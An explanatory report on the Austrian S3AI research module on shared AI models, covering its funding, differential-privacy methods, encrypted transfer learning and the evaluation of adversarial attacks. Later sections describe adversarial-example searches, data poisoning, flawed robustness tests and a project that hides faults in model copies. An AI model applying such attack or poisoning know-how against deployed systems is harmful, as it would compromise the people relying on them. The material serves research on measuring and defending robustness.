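# S3AI: the Austrian research module on security and safety for shared artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2023

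## What was S3AI, who took part and what was it meant to achieve?

S3AI, short for "Security and Safety for Shared Artificial Intelligence by Deep Model Design", was an Austrian research programme that ran from January 2020 to December 2023. It studied how organisations can share trained AI models without leaking private data, falling victim to attacks or losing control over how the models behave. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg (SCCH), a research company in Upper Austria, led the work, with mathematicians and computer scientists from nearby Linz as partners. Most of the money was public and came through COMET, a national scheme for joint research between science and industry.

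### Why share a model instead of data

Suppose two firms make plastic parts. The first has run its machines for ten years, and its staff have labelled thousands of sensor recordings according to whether the part was good or faulty. The second has just bought a new production line and has only a few dozen labelled recordings, but some show faults that the first firm has never seen. A fault detector trained on both collections would be useful to both firms. But the recordings also reveal machine settings, production volumes and, indirectly, who the customers are. Both firms have signed contracts to keep such information secret, so neither may hand over its data.

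The first firm can, however, hand over the detector it has trained. A trained model, or part of one, that one organisation gives another in place of its data is called a shared model. The second firm would probably adapt the detector, because its machines run at different pressures and temperatures. It would keep the parts of the network that detect general patterns, such as a sudden drop in pressure, and train the rest on its own few dozen recordings. Using what a model learned on one dataset to improve learning on another is called transfer learning. The first firm's recordings are the source domain (the data that supply the knowledge), and the second firm's are the target domain (the data on which the model now has to work).

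So far only the second firm has gained. Both could gain by using federated learning. Each firm trains its own copy of a model on its own data and sends only the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the copies into one global model and sends it back to the firms, and they usually repeat this over many rounds. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built a federated learning platform to predict faults in its accelerators, and research, healthcare and industry partners now use it too.

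In both arrangements the raw data stay where they are, but this gives limited protection because the parameters are derived from the training data, and an outsider can sometimes use them to reconstruct it. The Know-Center, a research centre in Graz that ran a sister module to S3AI, gives an example close to the one above, in which a company that offers its suppliers a pre-trained model may end up publishing the data behind it. Know-Center (2023) adds that a few steps are often enough to reconstruct training data. That claim comes from a promotional text, and "often" may overstate the risk, which depends heavily on the model and on how much of it the attacker can see.

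The first firm worries about leakage. The second firm did not observe the training, so it can't rule out that somebody tampered with the data. It also faces the risk that a rival who studies the model may find inputs that fool it. Even without any tampering or attack, the model can still fail on a machine unlike the ones it was trained on.

### The aim and the method

These worries correspond to the three challenges that S3AI took on. Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), one of the partners, lists them in its research database as preserving privacy, protecting against adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and guaranteeing that the system behaves as intended. According to JKU's *COMET-Modul Security and Safety for Shared Artificial Intelligence (S3AI)*, the overall goal was to lay the foundations for secure and safe shared AI systems, so the module was meant to produce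 theory and methods rather than a finished product.

The case for doing this was largely commercial. JKU describes a shift from sharing data to sharing the "hidden distributed representation" inside deep models, meaning the intermediate features that a network computes between its input and its answer. Companies that reuse these features save on development and data collection. The larger benefit, in JKU's account, is the otherwise unused value of data that cannot be shared between companies, especially where labelled examples are scarce, as they are for the second manufacturer with its few dozen recordings.

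S3AI's approach was to build security and safety into the model, on the principle that "security needs to be thought through from start to finish". The alternative is to train a model in the ordinary way and then add defences around it, for instance by encrypting the file or screening suspicious inputs. Such defences can work well while one company controls everything. Once a model is shared, though, its original owner no longer controls what surrounds it, and only the properties of the model itself go with it. That seems to be the best argument for the approach, and it is stronger for shared models than for models in general.

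The partners planned to combine distributed deep transfer learning with ideas from two older fields of mathematics, computational algebraic geometry and regularization. Computational algebraic geometry uses exact calculation to study the shapes that polynomial equations define, and it can help describe how a neural network divides up its possible inputs. Regularization adds a condition to a fitting problem, such as a penalty on extreme parameter values, so that noisy or scarce data don't lead to an absurd solution. In transfer learning, the condition can also encourage the model to rely on features that look alike in the source and target domains.

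JKU's description contains no numbers and doesn't specify what level of privacy to reach, which attacks to withstand or what error rate to guarantee. COMET applicants set their own target values, and the funding agency follows their progress, but S3AI's targets do not appear to be public. Outsiders can therefore judge the module only against the three challenges.

### Who took part

JKU founded SCCH in 1999. According to SCCH's *COMET Factsheet*, it did so under K plus, a forerunner of COMET, and SCCH has been a COMET centre since January 2008. In May 2025 it had the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff, some 84 of them scientists. According to SCCH's *COMET-Guideline* for prospective members, each company that joins as a partner pays a one-time fee of 3,200 euros to enter an association that co-owns the centre.

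S3AI built on SCCH's main research programme for 2019 to 2022. Two of that programme's flagship topics were transfer learning for industry, where labelled data are scarce, and privacy and security for learning across computing clouds. *SCCH*, an entry in the project database of the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), which manages COMET, lists both. The module let the centre pursue the riskier part of that agenda with less pressure to deliver something a company could use the following year.

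Two groups from JKU seem to have joined. The university has two entries for the module, with the same dates and funder. One has a long list of subject labels, including machine learning, neural networks and statistics. The other, *Security and Safety for Shared AI by Deep Model Design*, has labels such as algebra, geometry and computer algebra, and lists its partners only as "mit SCCH, etc." (with SCCH and others). Neither entry names an institute. The first group was most likely the Institute for Machine Learning, because the same subject labels come first in JKU's entry for a later SCCH programme, *COMET-Modul Integrated Software and AI Systems (INTEGRATE)*, which lists that institute as the participant.

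The Austrian Academy of Sciences announced that two research groups at RICAM, its institute for computational and applied mathematics in Linz, would be scientific partners from 2020 to 2023. Sergei Pereverzyev's group works on inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from their measured effects, as a scanner does when it turns X-ray readings into an image. Regularization is the standard tool of that field. The other group, under Josef Schicho and Christoph Koutschan, works on symbolic computation, which handles formulas exactly, whereas most software handles rounded numbers. Together, the groups cover both mathematical fields that the module was meant to draw on.

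Neither JKU nor the Academy mentions Battista Biggio's group at the University of Cagliari in Italy as a partner, so its membership is unconfirmed. The group would have been an obvious partner for research on attacks because it was among the first to study how to deceive learning systems.

No public list seems to exist of the companies that took part in S3AI. COMET's rules require a module to have at least three companies, and the applicants must name them to the FFG, but neither JKU nor the Academy names any company in connection with S3AI. The FFG does publish a long list of partners for SCCH's main programme of 2019 to 2022, including the steelmaker voestalpine, the machine builder ENGEL and Siemens Energy. These are partners of the centre as a whole, and it is unclear whether any of them joined the module. SCCH itself separated its modules from its other COMET projects in slides from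 2023, in which its research manager Lukas Fischer counted 23 company partners in twelve COMET projects and listed two COMET modules on a separate line.

### How a COMET module is paid for

A COMET module is a four-year, high-risk research programme attached to an existing Austrian competence centre and funded mainly by the state. The format was new when S3AI began. The FFG's *Programmdokument für das Kompetenzzentren-Programm COMET* (2020) explains that the agency and two ministries added it because the centres were increasingly working as contract researchers for companies and were losing the ability to open up new topics. To counter this, they fixed the public share of a module's costs at 80%. In an ordinary centre of SCCH's class (a "K1" centre), public money covers 40 to 55% of the costs and companies pay at least 40%. Modules may do only strategic research, which the partners define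 together, and may not run projects that serve a single company.

The FFG's *Guidelines for COMET Modules* (2024) give a worked example of module funding. The federal government pays at most 500,000 euros a year, and the provinces add half that amount, 250,000 euros. Together these must make up 80% of the total, which is therefore 937,500 euros. Companies must contribute at least 15% of the total and scientific partners at least 5%. Scientific partners may contribute their whole share in working time and materials, and companies may contribute in kind as well as in cash.

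| Who pays | Share | Euros per year | Euros over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government (maximum) | 53.33% | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Provinces (maximum) | 26.67% | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Companies | 15% | 140,625 | 562,500 |
| Scientific partners | 5% | 46,875 | 187,500 |
| Total | 100% | 937,500 | 3,750,000 |

These guidelines date from April 2024, more than four years after S3AI started and a few months after it ended, so they are not proof of what S3AI received. But the 80% rate and the federal ceiling of half a million euros a year were already in force in September 2020, so the sums for S3AI are unlikely to have been very different.

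When the FFG approved the first six modules, the Know-Center reported that four million euros were available for each. That is 250,000 euros more than the later rules allow. Rounding or slightly different limits in the first round could explain the difference.

S3AI was very probably one of the six modules, which would give it a budget of around four million euros, but no official list confirms this. The Know-Center names only its own module, but says that five of the six came from Styria, the province around Graz, which leaves one from elsewhere in Austria. S3AI came from Upper Austria and started in January 2020, the month before the Know-Center's module held its kick-off. The later rounds were too late for S3AI, since SCCH's next module began in 2022 and the third call opened in November 2022, according to the Styrian business agency SFG (2022).

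Under the 2024 guidelines, a module has a half-time review, mainly to give advice, and the consortium must send the FFG a final report and a publishable summary within three months of the end. The summary may stay unpublished if it would harm commercial use, or for reasons of security or data protection. No final report, summary, evaluation or official success story for S3AI appears to be public, though the partners may well have filed all the required reports. The Know-Center did publish a success story about its own module, on a method for transfer learning with encrypted data. The evidence for what S3AI achieved has to come from research papers that credit the module in their acknowledgements.

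### What followed at SCCH

INTEGRATE, SCCH's main programme, began in January 2023, before S3AI ended, and runs until December 2026. It is much broader than S3AI. FFG's *INTEGRATE* lists four goals: new kinds of computing such as quantum computers, AI systems that transfer from one setting to another, software tools that need little or no programming, and compliance with standards and regulations. The second goal is the closest to S3AI's subject. SCCH named "two COMET modules" among the flagship projects on which INTEGRATE would build. Judging by their dates, these must be S3AI and a module called DEPS.

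DEPS (Dependable Production Environments with Software Security) began in January 2022 and also ends in December 2026, according to the FFG's *The COMET Network* (2026). It works on protecting industrial software, for example by tying a program to a specific piece of hardware so that a stolen copy is useless. One of its projects, described in SCCH's *MODDIV*, builds directly on S3AI's results and extends this protection from programs to trained models. S3AI dealt with how a company can give a model away safely, while this project deals with how to keep one from being stolen. A neural network can perform equally well with many different parameter settings, and small random changes to them do little harm. A manufacturer could therefore produce many variants of one model that do the same job, and could hide subtle faults in them that take effect if somebody steals a copy.

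SCCH's newest module, QAE (Quantum Algorithm Engineering), runs from January 2026 to December 2029. It aims to bring quantum computing to industrial applications, including machine learning on quantum computers. None of the keywords in its FFG listing relate to shared models, privacy or security.

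## How can a model be shared without exposing the data behind it?

SCCH's researchers added random noise to the data before training, to keep the shared model from exposing it. Mohit Kumar, of SCCH and the University of Rostock, described the approach in two papers in 2021, one of them with SCCH colleagues, and extended it in a third in 2023. Only the 2023 paper credits S3AI, but it builds directly on the other two.

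### Differential privacy

All three papers rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released result can reveal about one entry or person in the data. Take two datasets, Y and Y′, that are the same except for one item, and train a model on each with a procedure A that involves some randomness. If nobody can tell from the finished model which dataset went in, the model gives away nothing about that item. Differential privacy allows a small, fixed departure from this ideal. For every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible results, it requires that

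Pr[A(Y) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(Y′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss bound, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, which Kumar sets at one in 100,000. At ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so, ignoring δ, changing the item makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. An attacker who starts with even odds between two possible values of the item can end up at most 52.5% sure of the right one. At ε = 10, exp(ε) is about 22,000, and the attacker can become almost certain.

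Later processing can't weaken the guarantee as long as it doesn't use the original data. Once the data are noisy enough, their owner can therefore train any kind of model on them and share it.

### Noise first, then training

Kumar (2021) describes the method in *Differentially Private Transferrable Deep Learning with Membership-Mappings*. The owner of the source domain has plenty of labelled data, while the owner of the target domain has many examples but labels for only a few.

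1. The source owner adds random noise to every number in the source data.
2. The source owner trains a classifier on the noisy data alone.
3. The target owner receives this classifier and never sees the source data.
4. The target owner trains a second classifier on the few labelled target examples, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and retrains on all of them, repeating this over four rounds.
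5. The target owner combines the two classifiers.

Kumar builds both classifiers from membership-mappings, a kernel-based alternative to neural networks. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two data points are, and the score falls towards zero as they move apart. A membership-mapping keeps a set of reference points, each the average of a small group of training points. For a new input, it outputs a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the reference points. The name comes from fuzzy logic, where a membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which something belongs to a set. Kumar favours membership-mappings because their weights come from a formula and a short calculation, whereas a neural network needs a long numerical search, a lot of data and somebody to choose its size.

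Each class gets its own autoencoder, a model that compresses an input to a few numbers (here at most 20) and then approximately rebuilds it from them. An autoencoder trained on eights rebuilds an eight well and a three badly, so the classifier picks the digit whose autoencoder makes the smallest error. For each class, the combined classifier rebuilds the input with the target autoencoder, with the source autoencoder, and with the source autoencoder followed by a correction that the target owner has fitted to the target data. It then picks the class with the smallest error from any of the three.

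A membership-mapping can have up to half as many reference points as there were training points. Without noise, it would hold something close to a compressed copy of the data, so sharing it with another company would be risky.

Kumar, Moser and colleagues (2021) give the noise formula as Algorithm 8 of *Information Theoretic Evaluation of Privacy-Leakage, Interpretability, and Transferability for Trustworthy AI*. For each number in the data, the algorithm draws a random r between 0 and 1 and adds

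- (d/ε) · ln(2r / (1 − δ)) if r is below (1 − δ)/2
- −(d/ε) · ln(2(1 − r) / (1 − δ)) if r is above (1 + δ)/2
- nothing if r falls in the narrow gap between them.

Here d is the largest change in a single number that the noise has to hide. For a pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), d = 1 covers the whole range. Suppose that the pixel is a mid-grey 0.5 and that r comes out as 0.25:

| ε | Noise added | New pixel value | Average size of noise over many draws |
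|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.93 | −6.43 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.19 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.1 the noise hides an individual picture, while at ε = 10 the picture is still easy to recognise. The gap in the middle has probability δ and would leave about 470 of the 47 million pixels unchanged in a collection of 60,000 images with 784 pixels each.

### One pixel or one picture

Although 0.1 is a small epsilon, the protection it gives depends on how much the two datasets may differ. Kumar lets them differ in only one entry of the data table. In MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, one entry is one pixel. The guarantee therefore hides whether a particular pixel was black or white, but it protects the whole image far less.

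If all 784 pixels change, the bound grows to up to 784 × 0.1 = 78.4. Since exp(78.4) is about 10 to the power of 34, a bound this large guarantees practically nothing. Two real digits differ by less than this because most pixels are black in both, but the bound for a whole image would still be far above 0.1. To guarantee 0.1 for any whole image, the average noise per pixel would have to rise from 10 to 7,840. The method adds no noise to the class labels.

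This undermines one of Kumar's comparisons. He calls his 95.1% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 better than an earlier result of 90% at ε = 0.5. The earlier method, published by Google researchers in 2016, protects a whole image together with its label, so the two epsilons measure different things. Kumar's classifier also learned from 9,000 target images that were not protected, since they never leave their owner in his set-up.

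Noise with an average size of 10 hides a great deal in practice, so an attacker may still be unable to recover the images. But the small epsilon doesn't prove that the images are safe, and a company that wants to protect whole production records would need to recalculate the bound for a whole record.

### How much does the source data contribute?

Kumar, Moser and colleagues defined measures of privacy leakage, interpretability and transferability that all have the form I(x; z) − H(x). The entropy, H(x), is the uncertainty about x, and the mutual information, I(x; z), is how much knowing z reduces that uncertainty. For privacy leakage, x is the private data and z is the noisy data. For interpretability, x is something people can understand, such as the class label, and z is again the noisy data. For transferability, x and z are the source model's and the target model's reconstructions of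 the same target example.

An exact calculation would require the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows, so the researchers estimate a lower bound by fitting a statistical model. Their estimates came close to the known answer on artificial data. The values can be negative and have no natural zero point, so they are useful mainly for comparing models on the same dataset.

The MNIST experiment used the 60,000 training images as the source domain. The target domain was 9,000 other images, of which only ten per digit were labelled, and another 1,000 images formed the test set. The researchers tried six values of epsilon from 0.1 to 10. They ran a similar comparison on detecting mental stress from heartbeat recordings.

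| Experiment | Model chosen for | Source classifier alone | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | least leakage | 17.6% | 95.1% |
| MNIST | highest transferability | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Stress, median of 48 people | least leakage | 34.1% | 96.5% |
| Stress, median of 48 people | highest interpretability | 36.0% | 96.2% |

Kumar, Moser and colleagues interpret the high accuracy of the combined classifier as robustness to noise, but it may come mostly from the target's own images. With the least leakage, the source classifier is right on 17.6% of the digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its autoencoders should rarely produce the best reconstruction, so the combined classifier can make little use of them. That is a sensible safeguard for the recipient, but it would mean that very little knowledge has passed between the two owners.

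Training the same method on the target data alone would show whether the source helps, but the paper has no such baseline for any of its experiments. The MNIST results suggest that the source can raise accuracy by about four percentage points, from 95.1% to 99.2%, but only in the model with the highest transferability, which also has the highest leakage. The source classifier alone does slightly better than that model.

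Further evidence comes from Kumar's own paper, in which he transferred a classifier from MNIST to USPS, another collection of digits, using 100 labelled target images. Accuracy was 92.2% with heavy noise in the source (ε = 0.1) and 92.4% with none, a difference well within the variation between runs. This suggests that the source was probably not contributing much. When he transferred from USPS to MNIST instead, raising the number of labelled target images from 100 to 500 lifted accuracy from 92.3% to 98.0%.

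The results on Office+Caltech256 are more favourable. This collection has photographs of ten kinds of object from four domains: the retailer Amazon, a webcam, a digital SLR camera and the Caltech256 image set. Each ordered pair of domains gives one transfer task, making twelve in all, with only three labelled target photographs per class. Kumar, Moser and colleagues averaged the results for each task over 20 random splits, with epsilon never above 1. Their most transferable private model beat every non-private method in their comparison on six of the twelve tasks. However, they compressed the image features using a calculation on Amazon's data, apparently without adding noise, so the privacy guarantee does not cover this step when Amazon is the source.

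For the same twelve tasks, Kumar reports a target-only baseline, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) trained on just the labelled target photographs. The baseline scores between 73.4% and 90.2%. It would have beaten the private model on both tasks in that list of six with dslr as the target. Kumar's own version at ε = 0.1 beats the baseline every time, by 4.5 points on average.

These gains depend far more on the target than on the source. They are between 6 and 8 points whenever the target is Amazon or Caltech256, and between 0.7 and 2.8 points whenever it is webcam or dslr. The most likely reason is that the method also learns from unlabelled target photographs, which the baseline ignores, and Amazon and Caltech256 have many more of them. For transfer from dslr to webcam, two very similar domains, the best non-private method reaches 95.5% and Kumar's private method reaches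 88.7%, so the noise seems to have destroyed much of what the private method could have learned from dslr.

The stress experiment offers the least support for transfer. Each example is a series of 217 successive intervals between heartbeats, about three minutes' worth, labelled "no-stress" or "under-stress". One randomly chosen person supplied the source data, and the researchers tested on 48 others. The source classifier was right 34.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy barely improves in the models chosen for interpretability, where the noise hides less information.

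The target owner had labels for half of each person's examples. Neighbouring examples share 216 of their 217 intervals. The researchers don't specify how they chose the labelled half, but if they chose it at random, nearly every test example had a near-copy among the labelled ones. The overlap also weakens the source person's privacy, because each heartbeat interval can occur in 217 examples, with fresh noise each time. The privacy bound for a single interval is then up to 217 times epsilon.

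### What S3AI paid for

Neither 2021 paper mentions S3AI, so neither counts as an output of the module. In one, Kumar, Moser and colleagues thank PETAI, an FFG project on private and explainable AI for healthcare, and the COMET programme in general. In the other, Kumar thanks the COMET centre SCCH, an EU project on medical data called Serums, and PRIMAL, which SCCH coordinated from January 2020 to September 2023.

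PRIMAL had much the same subject as S3AI but was closer to industrial use. According to FFG's *PRIMAL*, the goal was a software framework for building joint models from data that each party keeps private. The intended users included a machine manufacturer that wants to learn from its customers' data and a group of materials producers that want to build a joint model of molecules without showing each other their experiments. Two of the partners were the logistics company TGW and the welding specialist Fronius.

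*On Mitigating the Utility-Loss in Differentially Private Learning* (Kumar, Moser and Fischer, 2023) acknowledges S3AI among several other grants. It starts with the same noise and the same one-entry guarantee, then tries to reduce the loss of utility that the noise causes. Its "kernel affine hull machine" represents any input as a weighted combination of the training points, with weights that add up to one. The distance between an input and this combination shows how well the input fits the class. Before training, the method repeatedly smooths the noisy points with this machine until they fit it as well as the original data did. The classifier then learns from the smoothed points, which the researchers call fabricated data.

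To test privacy, they compared these distances for training examples and for new ones, with a score of zero meaning no difference. If the distances differ, an attacker could use them to work out who was in the training data, which is known as membership inference.

| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Score without smoothing | Score with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
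| MNIST | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.142 | 0.027 |
| Groceries (25 kinds of product) | 87.0% | 85.7% | 0.299 | 0.178 |
| Heartbeats (stress) | 94.4% | 88.2% | 0.252 | 0.091 |

These are averages over several settings, with ε between 1 and 32. On MNIST, smoothing removes four-fifths of the measured risk without reducing accuracy. On the heartbeat data, it lowers accuracy by six percentage points, which a medical user would notice. At ε = 1, the MNIST risk score was almost zero even without smoothing, which supports the view that one-entry noise can hide whole images better than the formal bound suggests. However, the score covers only one signal that an attacker might use, and Kumar and colleagues did not test the classifiers against a determined attacker.

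The privacy argument also has a small gap. The researchers reason that the fabricated data stay private because they are calculated from noisy data, but the method also uses the original data. It stops smoothing based on an error measured on the original data, and for large datasets it first sorts the original points into clusters. This information probably reveals little, but the guarantee for the noisy data doesn't cover it.

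The paper's setting with data spread over many owners is the closest to S3AI's purpose. Each owner trains a private classifier, and a coordinator picks the class with the smallest distance reported by any of them. With MNIST divided at random among 100 owners, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.2%, at a rather weak privacy guarantee of ε = 16. However, every owner sees every query. The owners can avoid this by uploading their models to a common server, but then it is again essential that the models themselves are private.

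*Beyond Federated Learning*, by Werner Zellinger and other SCCH researchers, may be another of the module's papers on this subject, but its attribution to S3AI is unconfirmed.

### Encryption instead of noise

S3AI's sister module in Graz, DDAI (Data Driven Artificial Intelligence), focused more on encryption. Know-Center lists the evaluation of encrypted data among its aims. Researchers at Know-Center and Graz University of Technology developed a transfer learning method, presented in *CryptoTL* (Walch, Sousa and colleagues, 2022). DDAI's published success story probably describes this method.

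CryptoTL uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without being able to read them. A server first trains a neural network on its own data. A client then encrypts its small dataset and sends it to the server, which runs the encrypted data through the lower layers of the network and returns the encrypted result. Only the client can decrypt the result, which it uses to train a few final layers. The researchers tested the method on detecting spam and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

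The model never leaves the server, so its owner keeps more control than under the SCCH method, but the client depends on the server for every prediction. One pass through the encrypted layers takes about a second on a notebook processor, though the server can process several inputs at once. Encrypted arithmetic restricts the network to additions and multiplications, so the researchers had to replace a standard neural network component with a polynomial that approximates it.

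Walch and colleagues avoid training on encrypted data because it requires too much computation. They cite an experiment at IBM in which a small three-layer network took a day and a half to process 60 encrypted MNIST images during training. Another team, using eight graphics processors, took more than five days to go through its training data twice.

Encryption hides the client's data from the server, but it can't stop the client from learning about the server's data through the answers. CryptoTL therefore also needs differential privacy. During training, the server limits how far each example can change the model and adds noise to the changes. This is Google's 2016 method, and it protects whole examples. The protection depends on the epsilon that the server chooses, so Walch and colleagues go too far in claiming that even a malicious client cannot reconstruct the server's data.

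The same kind of training now works for language models, but it makes them less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. The training protects each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), with an epsilon of at most 2. Google judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

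## How can one tell whether a shared model withstands attack?

Kumar's noise is meant to protect the data behind a shared model, not to stop an attacker from fooling the model. An attacker can do that with an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For example, the attacker might alter a few sensor readings from a faulty plastic part until the detector passes the part as good. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

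Sharing increases both risks. A company that receives the fault detector can inspect its parameters and calculate how each reading affects the answer, which an outsider would have to work out by trial and error. Researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the model a white-box attack. If several companies adapt the same detector, a weakness that one of them finds may also exist in the others' versions.

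The recipient also inherits the effects of any tampering with the training data. In transfer learning, any damage in the layers that the recipient keeps will remain. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, lists adapting a model from an untrusted source among the three main situations that expose a company to poisoning.

The survey credits S3AI in its acknowledgements, and two of its authors, Werner Zellinger and Bernhard Moser, worked at SCCH. Others belonged to Battista Biggio's group in Cagliari, which produced most of the module's papers on attacks. *AI Security and Safety* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides about the Cagliari group's work, lists S3AI among the group's recent projects. The module also supported *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), which examines how people understand attacks on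 machine learning.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

One can measure a model's robustness for a given input by the smallest change to that input that alters the model's answer. For a linear classifier, this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a detector uses two readings, x₁ and x₂, and calculates the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. A positive score means "good" and a negative score means "faulty". The weights are w = (3, 4) and the offset is b = −5.

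For the input (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The answer changes at the boundary, where the score is zero. Moving straight towards the boundary lowers the score by 5 per unit of distance, because the length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6 away.

The result depends on how one measures the size of a change. Researchers commonly use four measures, known as norms:

| Size of a change | Smallest change | Where it meets the boundary |
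|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 8/5 = 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 8/4 = 2 | (3, −1) |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |
| Number of readings changed (ℓ0) | 1 | (3, −1) |

A model may withstand tiny changes to every reading and still fail when somebody changes one reading a lot, so a claim of robustness means little unless it includes how the size of a change was measured.

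Deep networks have no such simple formula, because the effect of each reading varies from one input to another and the boundary bends. A search can follow the slope to a point on the boundary from which every small step looks worse, although a closer point exists elsewhere. A successful search therefore shows only that the smallest change needed to cross the boundary is no larger than the one it found, and a failed search does not rule out that such a change exists.

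A weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Many papers report robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each example by up to a fixed amount. Every adversarial example the test misses raises that figure.

### A better search

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), which credits S3AI, introduces a search called FMN for all four measures. FMN sets a limit on the size of the change and looks within that limit for the change that most favours a wrong answer. It raises the limit if the model still answers correctly, and otherwise lowers it to see whether a smaller change would work. The adjustments shrink over time, so the search settles close to the boundary. FMN's early estimates of the distance to the boundary use the same division as the 8/5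 above, which is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network.

The researchers compared FMN with four earlier methods on seven networks, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They tuned every method separately for each image, and then with a single setting for all images. These are the median changes for one CIFAR-10 network that its developers had trained to resist attack. A smaller number means a better search.

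| Measure | Best earlier method, tuned per image | FMN, tuned per image | Best earlier method, single setting | FMN, single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 13 | 14 | 32 | 16 |
| ℓ1 | 8.62 | 8.26 | 17.13 | 9.52 |
| ℓ2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

With careful tuning, the methods perform similarly on this network. FMN's advantage is that it still works well with a single setting, which matters to a company that can't tune a test for every image.

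On one of the MNIST networks the gap was much larger, even with tuning for each image. The only earlier method in the comparison that counted changed pixels had to change a median of 94 to fool the network, while FMN had to change 5. Used alone, the older method would have made the network look far harder to fool than it was. But on the same network, an earlier method found smaller changes than FMN when measured by straight-line distance (0.79 against 0.94), so testing with a single good method is not enough either.

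FMN is no longer the best method for any of the four measures. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attack methods under the same limit on computation. It scored each implementation by how close it came to the smallest changes that any method had found, with 100% as the maximum. For the number of changed values, FMN came second on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger photo collection. On CIFAR-10 it scored 85.3%, against 98.4% for the winner, σ-zero, which Biggio and several colleagues published in 2024. For straight-line distance, FMN came fifth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on ImageNet, behind DDN, a 2019 method that FMN builds on.

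Biggio and Maura Pintor, the first author of the FMN paper, also worked on *AttackBench*, so it is not an independent check, though their own method's middling results suggest that they didn't tilt it. Other grants paid for the benchmark, which is not an S3AI output. Its most useful finding for practitioners may be how much an attack's score depends on its implementation. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in a widely used library. No method reached 100%, and even a perfect score would only mean matching the best known result, which may still be larger than the true minimum.

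### Tests that fail without anyone noticing

A good search can still fail if somebody applies it badly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, also with S3AI funding, identified six ways in which this happens and devised an automatic warning for each:

- The search cannot calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change the input, because part of the model blocks the calculation.
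- The gradient is too noisy to be useful, often because the model contains random steps.
- The software returns its last attempt and discards an earlier one that had succeeded.
- The search stops too soon or takes steps of the wrong size.
- The tester attacks a simplified copy of the model that lacks the defence.
- The search gets stuck where no adversarial example is within reach.

The program warns that a search stopped too soon if the last ten steps still brought an improvement of at least 1%. To find out whether a search gets stuck, it removes the limit on how much the image can change. An attacker could then replace the whole image with one from another class, so a search that still fails must be at fault. The error of discarding successful attacks was previously unknown, and the researchers found it in the four most popular attack libraries.

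They then repeated the tests of seven published defences and corrected the errors:

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Robust accuracy, original test | Robust accuracy, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradient | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradient | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
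| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | Unfinished search | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on a copy without the defence | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search | 75% | 3% |

The researchers used only 100 images per model, but sampling error cannot explain drops this large. They chose most of these defences because earlier work had already shown the original tests to be wrong, so the table doesn't show how common such errors are. As a control, they tested a network trained on adversarial examples. It kept a robust accuracy of 48%, and none of the warnings appeared.

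The warnings appeared for all six of the more recent defences the researchers examined, which had reported robust accuracies between 47% and 90%. In each case the unlimited search failed on some images. This makes the reported accuracies doubtful, but the researchers did not produce lower ones. They also point out that the absence of warnings does not prove a defence is robust, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

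### Did the module produce a defence?

S3AI helped to fund *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020), which sped up detectors that reject suspicious inputs. Such a detector compares the network's internal features for a new input with stored reference points from each class. If the input resembles none of them, the detector refuses to classify it. Existing detectors kept thousands of reference points. FADER lets the designer set a small number and adjusts their positions during training. In the simplest detector for CIFAR-10, the number fell from 5,257 to 100, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.5% to 91.1%.

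This reduces the computation needed for detection, which would help on a factory device with little computing power. It doesn't make detection more reliable, since Crecchi and colleagues aimed to match the older detectors' resistance to attack. One of those detectors, deep neural rejection, also designed at Cagliari, later fell from 75% to 3% in the corrected test. FADER's developers had designed an attack specifically against it, but Pintor and colleagues did not re-test it. FADER needs a new test before anyone relies on it, because it is a faster version of a detector that failed badly.

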